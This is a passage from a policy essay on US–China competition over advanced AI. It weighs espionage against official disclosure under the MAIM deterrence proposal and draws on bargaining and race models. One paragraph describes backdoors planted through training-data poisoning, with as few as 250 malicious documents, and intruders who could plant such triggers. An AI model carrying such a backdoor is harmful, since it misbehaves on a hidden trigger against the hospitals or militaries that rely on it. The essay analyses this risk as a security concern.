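The standoff starts with espionage. Intelligence agencies learn what the rival is building, which also shows their saboteurs what to target. Hendrycks and colleagues think such spying is currently easy, and that at most companies a spy would need only one unknown flaw in the messaging program Slack or in an iPhone.

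Both governments then have to make clear how they would escalate, from spying to covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, and finally physical strikes on data centres. If each side knows these steps and that the other is ready to take them, it is less likely to mistake a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war.

Spies can misjudge what they find, so the paper also recommends that governments separate dangerous projects from data centres that only serve consumers. A state that can threaten sabotage can use the threat to demand inspections, so that its decisions don't rest on espionage alone. Under MAIM, these inspections are a form of official disclosure, but one that a rival obtains by threat.

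Much later, AI systems could carry out the inspections. An AI inspector would read the code and commands at a site and report only whether the site was building a dangerous new model. Human inspectors would be less safe because they remember what they see and may pass it on. Hendrycks and colleagues admit the idea is speculative.

The paper still calls for securing the weights against terrorists and disloyal insiders, who might use a stolen model to design a virus or attack a power grid. MAIM works by threatening something its target values, such as a large AI project. A terrorist group has no such project, so it has to be kept away from the weights altogether. A superpower can be deterred, so the paper treats its spying as tolerable, though it ranks the theft of weights as more serious.

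Some critics objected that states would see too little of each other's projects for MAIM to work. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this problem comes from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They also think states would have time to react. They say most projections put the period between fully automated AI research and superintelligence at months to years, although some critics fear it could be days or weeks.

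Hendrycks and Khoja also explain how sabotage can produce information. A worried state would begin with mild interference and increase it in steps. If its rival responded by hardening its projects and rejecting demands for transparency, the worried state would have ample confirmation of hostile intentions. This is a serious warning for advocates of strict secrecy, because their policy combines full hardening with silence. A country that hardened its weights while offering checkable facts would look rather different, but Hendrycks and Khoja don't discuss that case.

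### Spying compared with official disclosure

The main advantage of leaving the labs open is that China's spies can gather information without American consent. Official disclosure needs Washington's cooperation at every step, and a government can stop disclosing whenever it likes or choose facts that make it look good. The advantage matters most in a crisis, when the temptation to hide things is greatest.

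But nobody can limit a spy to harmless facts. Suppose a Chinese hacker gets into a lab's internal messages to find out how capable M is. One message gives M's score on a hacking test, which could safely go into an official package. The next describes a change to the training method that halves the computing needed. The hacker will take both, since the second is too useful for Chinese intelligence to ignore. Arnold makes the same point in AI Frontiers, describing a "fine line" between monitoring a rival and stealing its secrets. With official disclosure, the government that owns the secrets chooses what to share.

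Spying also makes later theft easier. Mahmood notes that insiders can supply intelligence that helps hackers target an attack, and can cover up the evidence afterwards. A spy placed only to follow M's progress would learn where the weights are and who has access to them. Someone already inside could then go on to steal the weights with little extra effort, even if Hendrycks and colleagues rank weight theft as a separate and graver step.

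The same access allows sabotage, which supporters of MAIM count as an advantage and which is why Delaney advises anyone who favours MAIM against pursuing SL5. But an intruder who can slow down a training run could also plant a backdoor, a secret trigger that makes a model misbehave. Mahmood describes experiments in which researchers did this by adding as few as 250 malicious documents to a model's training data, and the number needed didn't grow with the size of the model. MAIM needs China to be able to delay M, but a lab can't easily allow that without also letting China plant a backdoor in a model that American hospitals or the armed forces may later use.

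Leaving a lab open to spying in order to reassure one rival also exposes it to other intruders. The plan in Hendrycks and colleagues' paper would require security good enough to stop criminals and terrorists but not good enough to stop China. That is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale. Every state with strong hackers, including Russia, could break into a lab at that level.

AI is also making weaker attackers more capable. Lohn describes a Chinese operation that combined about twenty AI models to attack real organisations, using tools familiar to any competent hacker. It succeeded by trying many approaches rather than through great skill. If criminals can soon do what only states could do before, there may be no level of security that keeps out criminals but lets in superpowers. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves fear widely available AI hackers, which supports this concern. Official disclosure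 avoids the problem because Washington can give the facts only to Beijing, although Beijing may pass them on.

Hendrycks and Khoja have a better objection to the pairing proposal. They argue that states won't hurry to adopt verification without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage supplies one. If the United States first made its labs impenetrable, China would lose much of its power to demand inspections, and Washington might see no reason to go on disclosing. MAIM is also meant to keep projects "visible and vulnerable", and a China that knew exactly how far behind it was but couldn't do anything about it might not feel any safer.

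Protecting the weights wouldn't remove all of China's leverage, however. China could still threaten the cooling systems and power lines of American data centres, but its remaining options would be cruder and more likely to kill people. That gives Washington a continuing but uncomfortable reason to keep Beijing informed, because it depends on the threat of attacks that disclosure is supposed to prevent.

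The United States could reduce the risk of going silent later by starting to disclose before it finishes securing its labs. Arnold expects secure data centres to take years to build, and China's spies will keep gathering information in the meantime. Beijing could then compare Washington's statements with its own agents' reports, and learn how far to trust those statements before it has to rely on them. Waiting until the labs were secure would be simpler, but China would then receive its first official disclosure just as it lost its best means of checking it.

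## Which benefits of spying official disclosure can replace

China could gain at least eight benefits from spying on an American AI lab, and the US government could provide some of them much more easily than others. The answers below assume that China has some way to check what the US government says.

| What spying can give China | Could disclosure supply it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| How capable current models are | Mostly | Washington can share test results, and China can test models on sale for itself |
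| News of unreleased models | In part | Washington can declare the models it knows about, but China can't be sure the list is complete |
| Training compute | Mostly | Developers have exact records, though compute is a weak guide to ability |
| Research methods | No | A method worth stealing would help Chinese engineers as soon as they read it |
| Plans and intentions | In part | Washington can announce its plans but can't prove that it has no others |
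| Early warning of a breakthrough | In part | An official alert could arrive before a spy's report, if Washington chose to send it |
| A source the United States doesn't control | No | Washington approves everything it discloses |
| The option of a stolen copy | No | Nobody can run a model from a description of it |

Withholding research methods would hurt China's engineers more than its analysts. An analyst estimating the American lead needs to know how efficient American training is, and can work that out roughly from the compute and test scores in the package for model M. The engineers want the method itself. DeepSeek published its own methods in a January 2025 preprint describing how it had built R1. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* covers the updated, peer-reviewed version, which *Nature* published that September. In Science News' *A look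 under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, one of the reviewers, Subbarao Kambhampati, explains that the paper lets others verify the algorithms and improve them. Washington would want to avoid giving rivals that ability, even though such openness is good for science.

Plans are hard to disclose convincingly. If American officials were privately debating whether to use M for hacking, a spy might read a memo about it. The officials would have no plan to disclose until they decided, and if they decided to go ahead, they would probably keep quiet.

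### Arnold's four problems with watching a rival

Arnold's AI Frontiers essay criticises MAIM for assuming that the United States and China can each see how the other's AI is progressing. Arnold gives four reasons to doubt this: the easiest things to watch are weak proxies for progress, progress may come too fast, development is scattered across many labs, and spying can itself cause escalation. Disclosure would help with all four problems, but with some much more than others.

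Official disclosure helps most where a rival would otherwise rely on weak proxies for AI capability, such as chip counts. Chip counts miss new algorithms and architectures, which are hard to observe from outside and which a government won't willingly describe. But a test score reflects all of them. Washington could tell China that model M is much better at AI research than its predecessor without explaining which change made it better.

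Fast progress is harder for disclosure to handle. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff", in which AI reaches superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point questions the common assumption that great powers will recognise the critical threshold before a rival crosses it. Disclosure saves the time spies need to find a breakthrough, since the developer knows its own results first. But the company still has to tell the government, the government has to decide what to say, and China has to check it. Suppose Washington sends a package every three months and China needs a month to check each one. A breakthrough made the day after a package goes out could then stay unconfirmed for four months. That delay might be tolerable if the step from automated research to superintelligence takes years, but the disclosure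 is useless if the step takes days. Notice before a risky project starts would be more useful than a report on its results. Washington would also have most to gain from staying silent just after a breakthrough.

Disclosure works fairly well when development is spread across many labs. Arnold counts at least a dozen American labs working on frontier models, and several more in allied countries, such as Mistral in France. A foreign spy service has to infiltrate each one, whereas Washington can pass a law requiring American companies to report their work. Washington can't compel Mistral to report, and a company might hide a project from its own government, but the law would still cover more labs than most spy services could infiltrate. Arnold also thinks Chinese labs are harder to infiltrate than American ones. If both governments disclosed, the United States might therefore learn more than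 China did, at least until American labs finished improving their security.

Spying is also dangerous in itself. Arnold recalls that Washington and Moscow tacitly tolerated some of each other's espionage during the Cold War, yet botched missions still came close to causing dangerous escalation. An official briefing involves no network intrusion that the other side could mistake for sabotage, but disclosure reduces the danger only as far as it persuades China to spy less. China would be unwise to stop spying just because Washington had started talking, since its spies are one way to check what Washington says.

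### What people have learned about the DeepSeek-R1 surprise

R1 is Arnold's main example of what an observer misses by watching hardware. DeepSeek built it with far less infrastructure than American companies used for their frontier models, and its developers credited much of this to better algorithms. Evidence that has emerged since January 2025 supports part of that account and complicates the rest.

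Much of the evidence that could have warned Washington was public. *Written Testimony of Tim Fist* (2025), given to a House subcommittee, says that DeepSeek's research was openly available and that the company was known to rely on American chips. According to The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'*, Chinese media had profiled the company admiringly since 2023, and some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. American intelligence agencies may have known more than they have made public. In the Hoover Institution's *China's AI Breakthrough*, one speaker remembers a meeting at which R1 surprised the China specialists but not the people from AI companies, who had been following DeepSeek for some time.

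Langan Riekhof and Lin (2026), in *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, attribute the R1 shock to a mistaken belief in Washington that China couldn't produce globally competitive AI at scale. They describe a similar failure in Vietnam in 1968, when American analysts saw signs of a Communist build-up but didn't expect a major offensive during the Tet holiday. So R1 is good evidence that hardware is a poor guide, but weaker evidence that Washington needed more spies. An official statement from Beijing would have been hard to overlook, but officials who were sure China was far behind might still have taken it for a boast.

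R1 was also a smaller advance than it first seemed. Fist estimated that DeepSeek's best work was about eight months behind the American state of the art. V3, the model R1 was built on, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had reportedly finished training eight months earlier. Fist thought it likely that V3 had been cheaper to train, but pointed out that Washington's first reaction relied entirely on DeepSeek's own account of its achievements.

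That account has changed twice. DeepSeek originally said the computing used to train V3 cost $5.6 million. Eight months after R1's release, the *Nature* paper added $294,000 for turning V3 into R1, a figure that CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* calls the company's first estimate of R1's training costs. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and the FBI said the $5.6 million left out the cost of data that DeepSeek had obtained through malicious distillation. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies date DeepSeek's organised campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models from late 2024. China's embassy dismissed the allegations. V3 came out in December 2024, so the dates alone don't show how much V3 or R1 relied on American models.

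If the agencies are right, better algorithms explain less of DeepSeek's success than Arnold assumed. His criticism of monitoring hardware would still hold, because counting DeepSeek's chips wouldn't have revealed the distillation either. The $5.6 million figure could also be accurate for computing and still give a false idea of what it cost to reach that level of ability.

### What a government can leave out

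A government that makes official disclosures chooses what to show, while a spy may come across something it meant to hide. The overall picture can therefore be wrong even if every disclosed statement is true. Checking each statement doesn't solve this selection problem.

The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), measured how much the choice of tests can matter. DeepSeek released a newer model, V4 Pro, with test results that put it about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI then ran its own tests.

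In CAISI's results, which covered 16 benchmarks and 35 models, V4 Pro was about eight months behind. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, V4 Pro scored 90 percent and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 91. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, they scored 44 and 60 percent. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result, so the company hadn't inflated that score. The six-month difference came largely from which tests each side counted. CAISI had committed to its list before seeing the results, so it couldn't choose tests to make the Chinese model look bad.

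DeepSeek has a product to promote, so a reader can guess that it picked flattering tests. Washington's motives would be harder to guess. Arnold expects a state to understate its progress to avoid sabotage, but a state might also exaggerate to discourage a challenge. Suppose M leads the best Chinese model by 3, 4, 6, 9, 14 and 18 months on six different tests, an average of nine months. Washington could truthfully report an average of just over four months by including only the three smallest leads, or almost fourteen by including only the three largest.

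The two governments could prevent this by agreeing on the tests before anyone runs them, and by letting China choose some. But agreed tests only help with models China knows about. Washington could describe M honestly without mentioning a better model, N. China wouldn't know to ask about N, whereas a spy sent to find out about M might hear about N in conversation.

Spies make mistakes too, and a government can feed them false information. Langan Riekhof and Lin cite the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq, in which American analysts judged, partly because Saddam Hussein had deceived inspectors before, that Iraq was continuing its programmes for weapons of mass destruction. After the invasion, American forces found no such programme. Spying is still worth having as an independent source because its errors have different causes from Washington's omissions, so when the two sources conflict, China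 knows that something needs explaining. Hardening would weaken that source. China would keep its satellites and other outside means of watching, but those are unlikely to reveal a model like N.

### Guaranteed access in place of a stolen copy

Even complete and honest disclosure would not replace China's option of stealing a model's weights, which might let it catch up if its own developers fall too far behind.

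The value of the insurance depends on China's other prospects. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Slower progress at home would make a stolen model more valuable, although a chip shortage would also limit how widely China could use it. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* argues that a lead of a few months hardly matters to armed forces, which take years to absorb new AI. If so, China needs less insurance than it might think. That argument is much less reassuring if the leading model speeds up AI research, because the lead could then grow.

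Washington could offer China a different kind of insurance by guaranteeing it a share of what American AI produces. Researchers call this benefit sharing, and it can mean money, technology or use of the models. Most published proposals are aimed at other countries. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests benefit sharing as a way to attract states that are not at the forefront of AI, but counts China among those that are. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and colleagues (2025) describe two altruistic motives, both concerned with developing countries, and one geopolitical motive. One of their examples of the geopolitical motive is securing American market share relative to China, which is unlikely to reassure Beijing.

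*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, from Oxford, would combine technology transfer with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. That is sensible for most recipients, but much of a stolen model's usefulness to China would come from capabilities such as hacking. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* warns against leaving poorer countries too reliant on American or Chinese control. China would have even more reason to object to depending on the United States, its main rival.

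*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, offers a proposal much closer to this case. It models a race between two states. Each can fund research, which sometimes produces a discovery and sometimes an accident that harms both. The first to reach transformative AI gains from it in every later period, and the other loses. The model allows a bargain based on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers states help with civilian nuclear technology in return for not seeking weapons. In the model's version, the trailing state stops its research, and each time the leader makes a discovery it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

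Payment alone may not persuade the trailing state to stop racing. As the leader pulls ahead, the trailing state's threat to resume racing stops being credible, and the leader has no more reason to pay. The trailing state expects this and refuses the deal. Sharing knowledge keeps the trailing state close enough for its threat to remain credible. When the stakes are high, though, the deal may hold only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, both states keep the bargain when they are two discoveries apart. With a gap of one, the trailing state would rather race, and with a gap of three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing.

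Letting China use M over the internet would be more like the payments than the shared knowledge, because Washington could cut off access once China was too far behind to respond. Sharing the training methods would be more credible, but it would give away secrets that hardening is meant to protect. Even when the bargain in the model succeeds, the leader keeps its final discovery to itself and is certain to win. The trailing state accepts defeat in advance and is compensated for it, so the bargain doesn't insure it against losing.

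The earlier algebra about theft gives a rough idea of how good a guarantee would have to be. Let *s* be the share of the gap between winning and losing that guaranteed access would close, and *q* the chance, in Beijing's view, that Washington keeps its promise. If theft would close the whole gap and the promise matters only when theft fails, the expected difference between winning and losing is

(1 − *p*) × (1 − *qs*) × (*W* − *L*).

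In the earlier example, better security cut the chance of theft, *p*, from 0.8 to 0.1, and the share of the stakes that depended on winning rose from 20 to 90 percent. Disclosure would bring that share back to 20 percent if *qs* were about 0.78. If access closed half the gap and Beijing thought the promise had a 50 percent chance of being kept, *qs* would be 0.25, and about two thirds of the stakes would still depend on who won.

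Beijing also has reason to doubt that it would get the real model. According to The Next Web, the September advisory suggested that American companies subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers without telling them. A Chinese ministry using M would have to wonder whether its answers were altered too, and Washington would have good reason to suspect the ministry of distillation, but neither problem would arise if China had stolen the weights.

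Guaranteed access could still give China some of what it would want from a copy, such as help with medicine or industry, and so make falling behind less harmful. But Washington would still be able to cut off that access. It could make this harder to do by letting China run M in sealed hardware on Chinese soil, but Chinese engineers would then have the weights in a building they controlled, with as long as they liked to try to extract them.

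## Whether accurate information calms a rival or alarms it

Suppose Washington gives Beijing an accurate account of model M, and Beijing's experts confirm it. Whether this makes a Chinese attack less likely depends on what Beijing already believed and feared.

### Two reasons why states fight

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states fight. War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Let *v* be the chance that state A would defeat state B, and let *a* and *b* be their respective losses from a war, as shares of what they are disputing. Any settlement that gives A a share between *v* − *a* and *v* + *b* leaves both better off than a war. If A has a 60 percent chance of winning and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of what is in dispute, that range is 50 to 70 percent.

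Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational governments might fight anyway. One is private information. Governments know more about their own strength and determination than their rivals do, and they often have a reason to mislead those rivals. In 1904 Japan's chief of staff put the chance of beating Russia at about even, while Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and so refused to compromise. Japan couldn't correct them, because Russia had no reason to believe a boast and explaining how Japan planned to win might have ruined the plan. American officials would face both difficulties with M. Giving the rival facts it can check would help it believe them, and leaving out the training methods would protect the American equivalent of the war plan.

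The other reason is a commitment problem. Two states can agree exactly on how strong each of them is, now and in the future, and still fight, because the rising state can't bind itself not to demand more once it is stronger. Fearon puts preventive war in this category. Suppose A's chance of winning will rise from *v*₁ this year to *v*₂ next year and stay there, and that both states value each year δ times as much as the year before. B does better by attacking now if

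δ*v*₂ − *v*₁ > *b*(1 − δ)²,

where *b* is now the cost of war to B, counted in years of full control of the disputed prize. If *v*₁ is 0.5, *v*₂ and δ are both 0.9, and *b* is 0.5, attacking is worth 4.5 such years to B. Waiting is worth at most 1.45, even if A concedes everything in the first year.

Neither state in this example is mistaken about anything. B attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept later, and it may do so even if it doesn't expect an invasion. If China is in B's position, an accurate report on M will prevent an attack only if China had overestimated how strong the United States would become. Powell (2006) assumes that both sides have complete information, which isolates the causes of war that more information can't remove. Fearon suggests that a rising state can sometimes avoid being attacked by giving away part of the source of its new strength, which is also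 the reasoning behind sharing AI's benefits.

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, look at how the United States could show that it wouldn't use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They see two main obstacles. Penalties that would hold a government to its word today might seem trivial once AI had made it far richer and more powerful. Even a sincere promise may also not last, because governments change and leaders may want different things once they are dominant.

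M's test scores don't help with either problem, and disclosing them could make restraint harder to demonstrate. Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible while a rival still doubts that AI can bring a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one against the rival. A checked report on M might remove the second doubt, and Beijing would then have to rely more heavily on American promises.

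The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's distinction to AI and reaches a similar view. It argues that shared knowledge of frontier AI should reduce the chance of war, all else equal, but that a country might learn something that frightens it. It describes credible commitments as the most important way to prevent a war over AI, but very difficult to create.

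### An illustration with numbers

The numbers in this example are made up. A rival that attacks the leader's AI programme always succeeds, but loses 30 by attacking. If the leader achieves a breakthrough, the rival loses 20 if it can steal a copy and 100 if it can't. While theft is possible, the rival never attacks, because even if a breakthrough were certain, it would lose less than by attacking.

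Once the leader hardens its labs, a rival that puts the chance of a breakthrough at 40 percent expects to lose 40 by waiting, so it attacks. If the leader shows the rival whether a breakthrough is coming, the rival attacks only when one is. If the 40 percent estimate is accurate, full disclosure cuts the chance of an attack from 100 percent to 40 percent.

Suppose a rival would lose 100 if another state achieved an AI breakthrough, and would lose more than 20 but less than 100 by attacking to prevent it. If the rival puts the chance of a breakthrough at 20 percent, it expects to lose 20 by waiting, so it waits. Accurate disclosure would give it a reason to attack in the one case in five when a breakthrough is coming.

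| Rival's estimate of a breakthrough | Chance of attack without disclosure | Chance of attack with full disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 100 percent | 40 percent |
| 20 percent | 0 percent | 20 percent |

So disclosure makes the leader safer only if the rival's estimate starts above 30 percent. The rival gains either way, because its expected loss falls from 30 to 12 if it was pessimistic and from 20 to 6 if it was relaxed. Beijing could therefore sincerely welcome disclosures that made the United States less safe.

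Full disclosure isn't always the best choice, even with a pessimistic rival. Suppose the leader agrees to a crude test that detects 40 percent of breakthroughs and never gives a false alarm. The rival that initially put the chance of a breakthrough at 40 percent will see an alarm, and attack, 16 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent under full disclosure. After a clean result, it will lower its estimate to about 29 percent, just low enough for it to wait. This is an argument for the broad bands in M's package, but an uncomfortable one, because the crude test works by leaving the rival unaware of most breakthroughs, and a rival that understood this would press for a better test.

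The example also assumes that attacks always work. If they work only half the time, attacking makes sense only when a rival puts the chance of a breakthrough above 60 percent. The rival at 40 percent would then wait if it were told nothing, and full disclosure would raise the chance of an attack from zero to 40 percent. Less reliable sabotage makes disclosure more likely to do harm, because more rivals would attack only if they were sure of a breakthrough.

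Some disclosures would make an attack more likely to succeed. Karl Mueller, a contributor to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), warns that openness about how a country develops its technology may reduce a rival's suspicions but also tends to improve the rival's ability to attack. M's package therefore leaves out the addresses of its data centres.

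It is hard to tell which row of the table describes China. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of language model will lead to superintelligence. If China's leaders share that scepticism, China is closer to the relaxed rival, and proof of M's abilities might change their minds. American officials would need to know a good deal about Chinese thinking to judge whether disclosure was safe, and the answer could change within months.

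### Why silence can count as bad news

A leader whose rival is relaxed may want to say nothing, but the rival may draw conclusions from the silence. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained why this happens when people can prove facts but can't fake the proof. In their standard case, a seller knows how good a product is. Sellers of the best products will prove their quality, which lowers buyers' opinion of those who stay quiet. The best of the remaining sellers then have a reason to prove theirs too, and this continues until only sellers of the worst products have nothing to gain from speaking.

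Suppose the American lead could be 2, 4, 8 or 16 months, each equally likely, and that China finds a shorter lead more reassuring. If Washington always stayed silent, China would assume the average, 7.5 months. If the lead were 2 or 4 months, Washington would therefore do better to prove it. China would then take silence to mean 8 or 16 months, an average of 12, so Washington would also do better to prove a lead of 8 months. In the end, Washington would stay silent only if the lead were 16 months, and China would infer that lead from the silence.

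The argument holds only if Washington could prove the size of its lead easily and without revealing secrets, and if China knows this. Neither is true today. Nobody has a mature way of proving much about an unreleased model, and a proof might reveal secrets, so a government with a small lead could reasonably keep quiet. Governments also keep quiet to strengthen their bargaining position. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites work by Meirowitz and Sartori, who argue that states may prefer to hide their capabilities for this reason even when doing so makes war more likely. Washington might also want to look formidable to deter China, in which case it would be eager to prove a long lead, and silence would suggest a short one.

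Better verification would weaken these excuses. If American officials could easily prove that M was only two months ahead of the best Chinese model, refusing to do so would suggest that the lead was much longer. Developing verification tools would therefore also make it harder for Washington to stay silent without alarming Beijing. The two governments could limit this problem by agreeing in advance never to discuss certain subjects, such as training methods, so that silence about them would reveal nothing about recent developments.

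By contrast, a rival is likely to ignore statements that nobody can check. In Fearon's bargaining model, a state can announce how willing it is to fight before its opponent makes a demand. If the state gives up nothing by making the announcement, the opponent makes the same demand whatever it hears, because the state would say whatever got it the best deal, regardless of its actual willingness to fight. An American assurance that M is harmless would have about as little effect if the rival could not check it.

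### What models of technology races find

Researchers have also modelled how information affects a race to build a dangerous technology. The danger in these models is an accident, which becomes more likely when a state cuts corners on safety to go faster.

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents the earlier of two closely related models. Each competitor has a level of capability and can improve its performance by giving up safety. The best performer always wins, and may cause a disaster that affects everyone if it has skimped on safety. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary, a race between bitter rivals is more dangerous when everyone's capability is public than when each competitor knows only its own.

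This happens because a leader that knows its rival is close behind gives up as much safety as it must to stay in front. The leader's chance of avoiding disaster equals

Δ / η,

up to a maximum of 1. Here Δ is the gap in capability, on a scale where 1 is the performance a state gains by abandoning safety altogether. Enmity, η, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a state minds losing. At 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. With full enmity and a gap of 0.2, the leader accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. With a gap of 1 or more, it takes no risk at all.

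Emery-Xu and colleagues changed the assumption that the best performer always wins. In their model, two states draw their capabilities at random, and luck can let the weaker one win. A number called decisiveness, *m*, sets how much performance matters compared with luck. If the states' performances are *k*₁ and *k*₂, state 1 wins with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))).

When *m* is 0, both states are equally likely to win the race, and when *m* is very large, the better performer almost always wins. At *m* = 6, a state that is 0.1 ahead wins about 65 percent of the time.

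Public information may then show states that they are far apart, which leads them to compete less, or that they are close, which leads them to cut corners to win. In the paper's main example, where enmity is 0.9, public information is safer than private information when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. When luck matters a lot, giving up safety gives little advantage, so even close rivals are less tempted to do it. The model also includes a case in which states don't know even their own capabilities. This is never more dangerous than each state knowing only its own, but a developer that tests its own models can't return to that ignorance.

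It isn't clear how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a race to be highly decisive when the technology is a further version of an existing one and researchers know how effort turns into results. Training a larger language model seems to fit that description, which counts against disclosure between close rivals. Unexpected new algorithms would make the race less predictable.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with two Cold War races. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev bluffed that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would give up. Instead the United States, whose analysts already overestimated the Soviet programme, rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues think the Americans might not have raced so hard if the Soviet leadership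 had backed up its claims.

The launch of Sputnik the same year provided accurate information that anyone with a radio could confirm. President Eisenhower had been content to let the American satellite programme proceed slowly. After Sputnik he gave it priority, and the first American satellite followed four months later. These cases fit the model well, but they were chosen to illustrate it, so they are weak evidence that it predicts how states behave.

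According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which also models a risky technology race, finds that a larger gap makes the race safer when enmity is low but more dangerous when enmity is high.

A more basic limitation of these models is that a state that falls behind can race harder or give up, but it can't attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues explicitly exclude wars to stop a rival's progress. Adding the option of attack could reverse the effect of a large gap. News that M is three years ahead might persuade Chinese developers that cutting corners is pointless, but also give China's leaders a stronger motive for sabotage. If the reported lead were only three weeks, that motive might weaken, but both sides might become careless about safety. American officials would have to decide whether sabotage or carelessness worried them more.

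Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Bas and Coe in which a strong state watches a weaker one try to build new weapons. Whether the strong state starts a preventive war depends more on how soon it expects the weapons to be ready than on whether the programme exists. China would be the weaker party in AI, but the same reasoning applies to the notice of future training runs in M's package. With six months' warning of a much larger run, Beijing has time to ask questions and negotiate, but it also knows how long it has left to attack.

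### How likely a preventive attack is

The 42 percent chance of effective Chinese sabotage is the product of two of Delaney's estimates, 70 and 60 percent. Delaney also gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war, which lowers the figure to about 25 percent. That is the chance that the whole sequence occurs and slows American AI, not the chance of an attack. The other 17 percentage points cover cases in which China sabotages American AI and the United States does not back down, which are probably the most dangerous.

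The three steps also affect one another. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. Delaney also doubts that China would attack partly because it might expect to keep up, perhaps by stealing weights even after AI systems had begun to speed up their own development. Successful hardening would prevent that theft, so Delaney's 60 percent estimate for sabotage might be too low if American weights are secure.

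RAND researchers have generally been more doubtful about the danger of preventive war. In a comparison of published views, Patell and Guest put Burdette and colleagues at the low end on its likelihood and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang at the high end. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that raise or lower the pressure to attack. The newsletter Import AI summarizes their answer to whether the AI race makes war more likely as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. It adds that people who advise governments may make a preventive attack attractive by explaining how much AI could change the world. An American official who briefs Beijing on M faces the same problem.

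Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the AI race would lead to war only if it gave leaders a motive to attack and deterrence failed. Deterrence has usually worked, and leaders rarely take large risks knowingly, though Mueller thinks small or deniable attacks are harder to prevent. China might not want to stop American progress, because it could let the Americans reach advanced AI first, then copy what they had done and try to put it to better use. But that strategy depends partly on espionage, so it would become less attractive as American labs became more secure.

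Fearon, writing in the same collection thirty years after the original article, doubts that advanced AI would let one nuclear power dominate another. An AI-designed first strike would have to destroy almost every enemy weapon without a realistic test, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and keep its command systems off any network. A country with well-protected nuclear forces could therefore resist coercion even by a much richer and more advanced opponent.

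If China's leaders accepted this, they would expect to lose far less from an American breakthrough than the 100 in the illustration. If the expected loss were below 30, they wouldn't attack, whatever they learned about M. A convincing argument about what AI can't do to China's nuclear forces might therefore calm Beijing more than any fact about an American model. Mueller cautions, however, that leaders act on what they believe about AI, whether or not it's true. Mueller advises the United States not to exaggerate AI's military potential, but notes that companies have strong reasons to exaggerate it to attract investment. Official test results could help if they showed that a model fell short of its developer's claims.

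Kreps is more optimistic about openness, arguing that the most dangerous period is before very advanced AI arrives, when each state is unsure what the other has. The United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises under similar uncertainty between 1945 and 1962. Kreps thinks published evaluations and information about computing would let rivals track one another's progress and avoid assuming the worst, even if model designs stayed secret. This is a good argument about wars that start from a misreading, but it is much weaker if China reads the situation correctly and still expects to lose its independence.

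Other RAND work focuses on making the transition less dangerous. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) argues that the United States should put avoiding strategic disaster ahead of winning the race. Both approaches would make Washington less dependent on guessing how Beijing will react to particular news.

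### Tying disclosure to agreed limits

Some researchers think information calms rivals mainly when both sides have agreed on what each may do. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, makes the most detailed case for such limits.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) tests the plan of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang against the usual conditions for deterrence. A state has to draw a red line that its rival must cross to reach the forbidden result, and be able to see when the rival crosses it. Fully automated AI research, the example Hendrycks has given, is a poor red line because it comes very late, developers approach it gradually, and an outsider can't easily tell when they have reached it.

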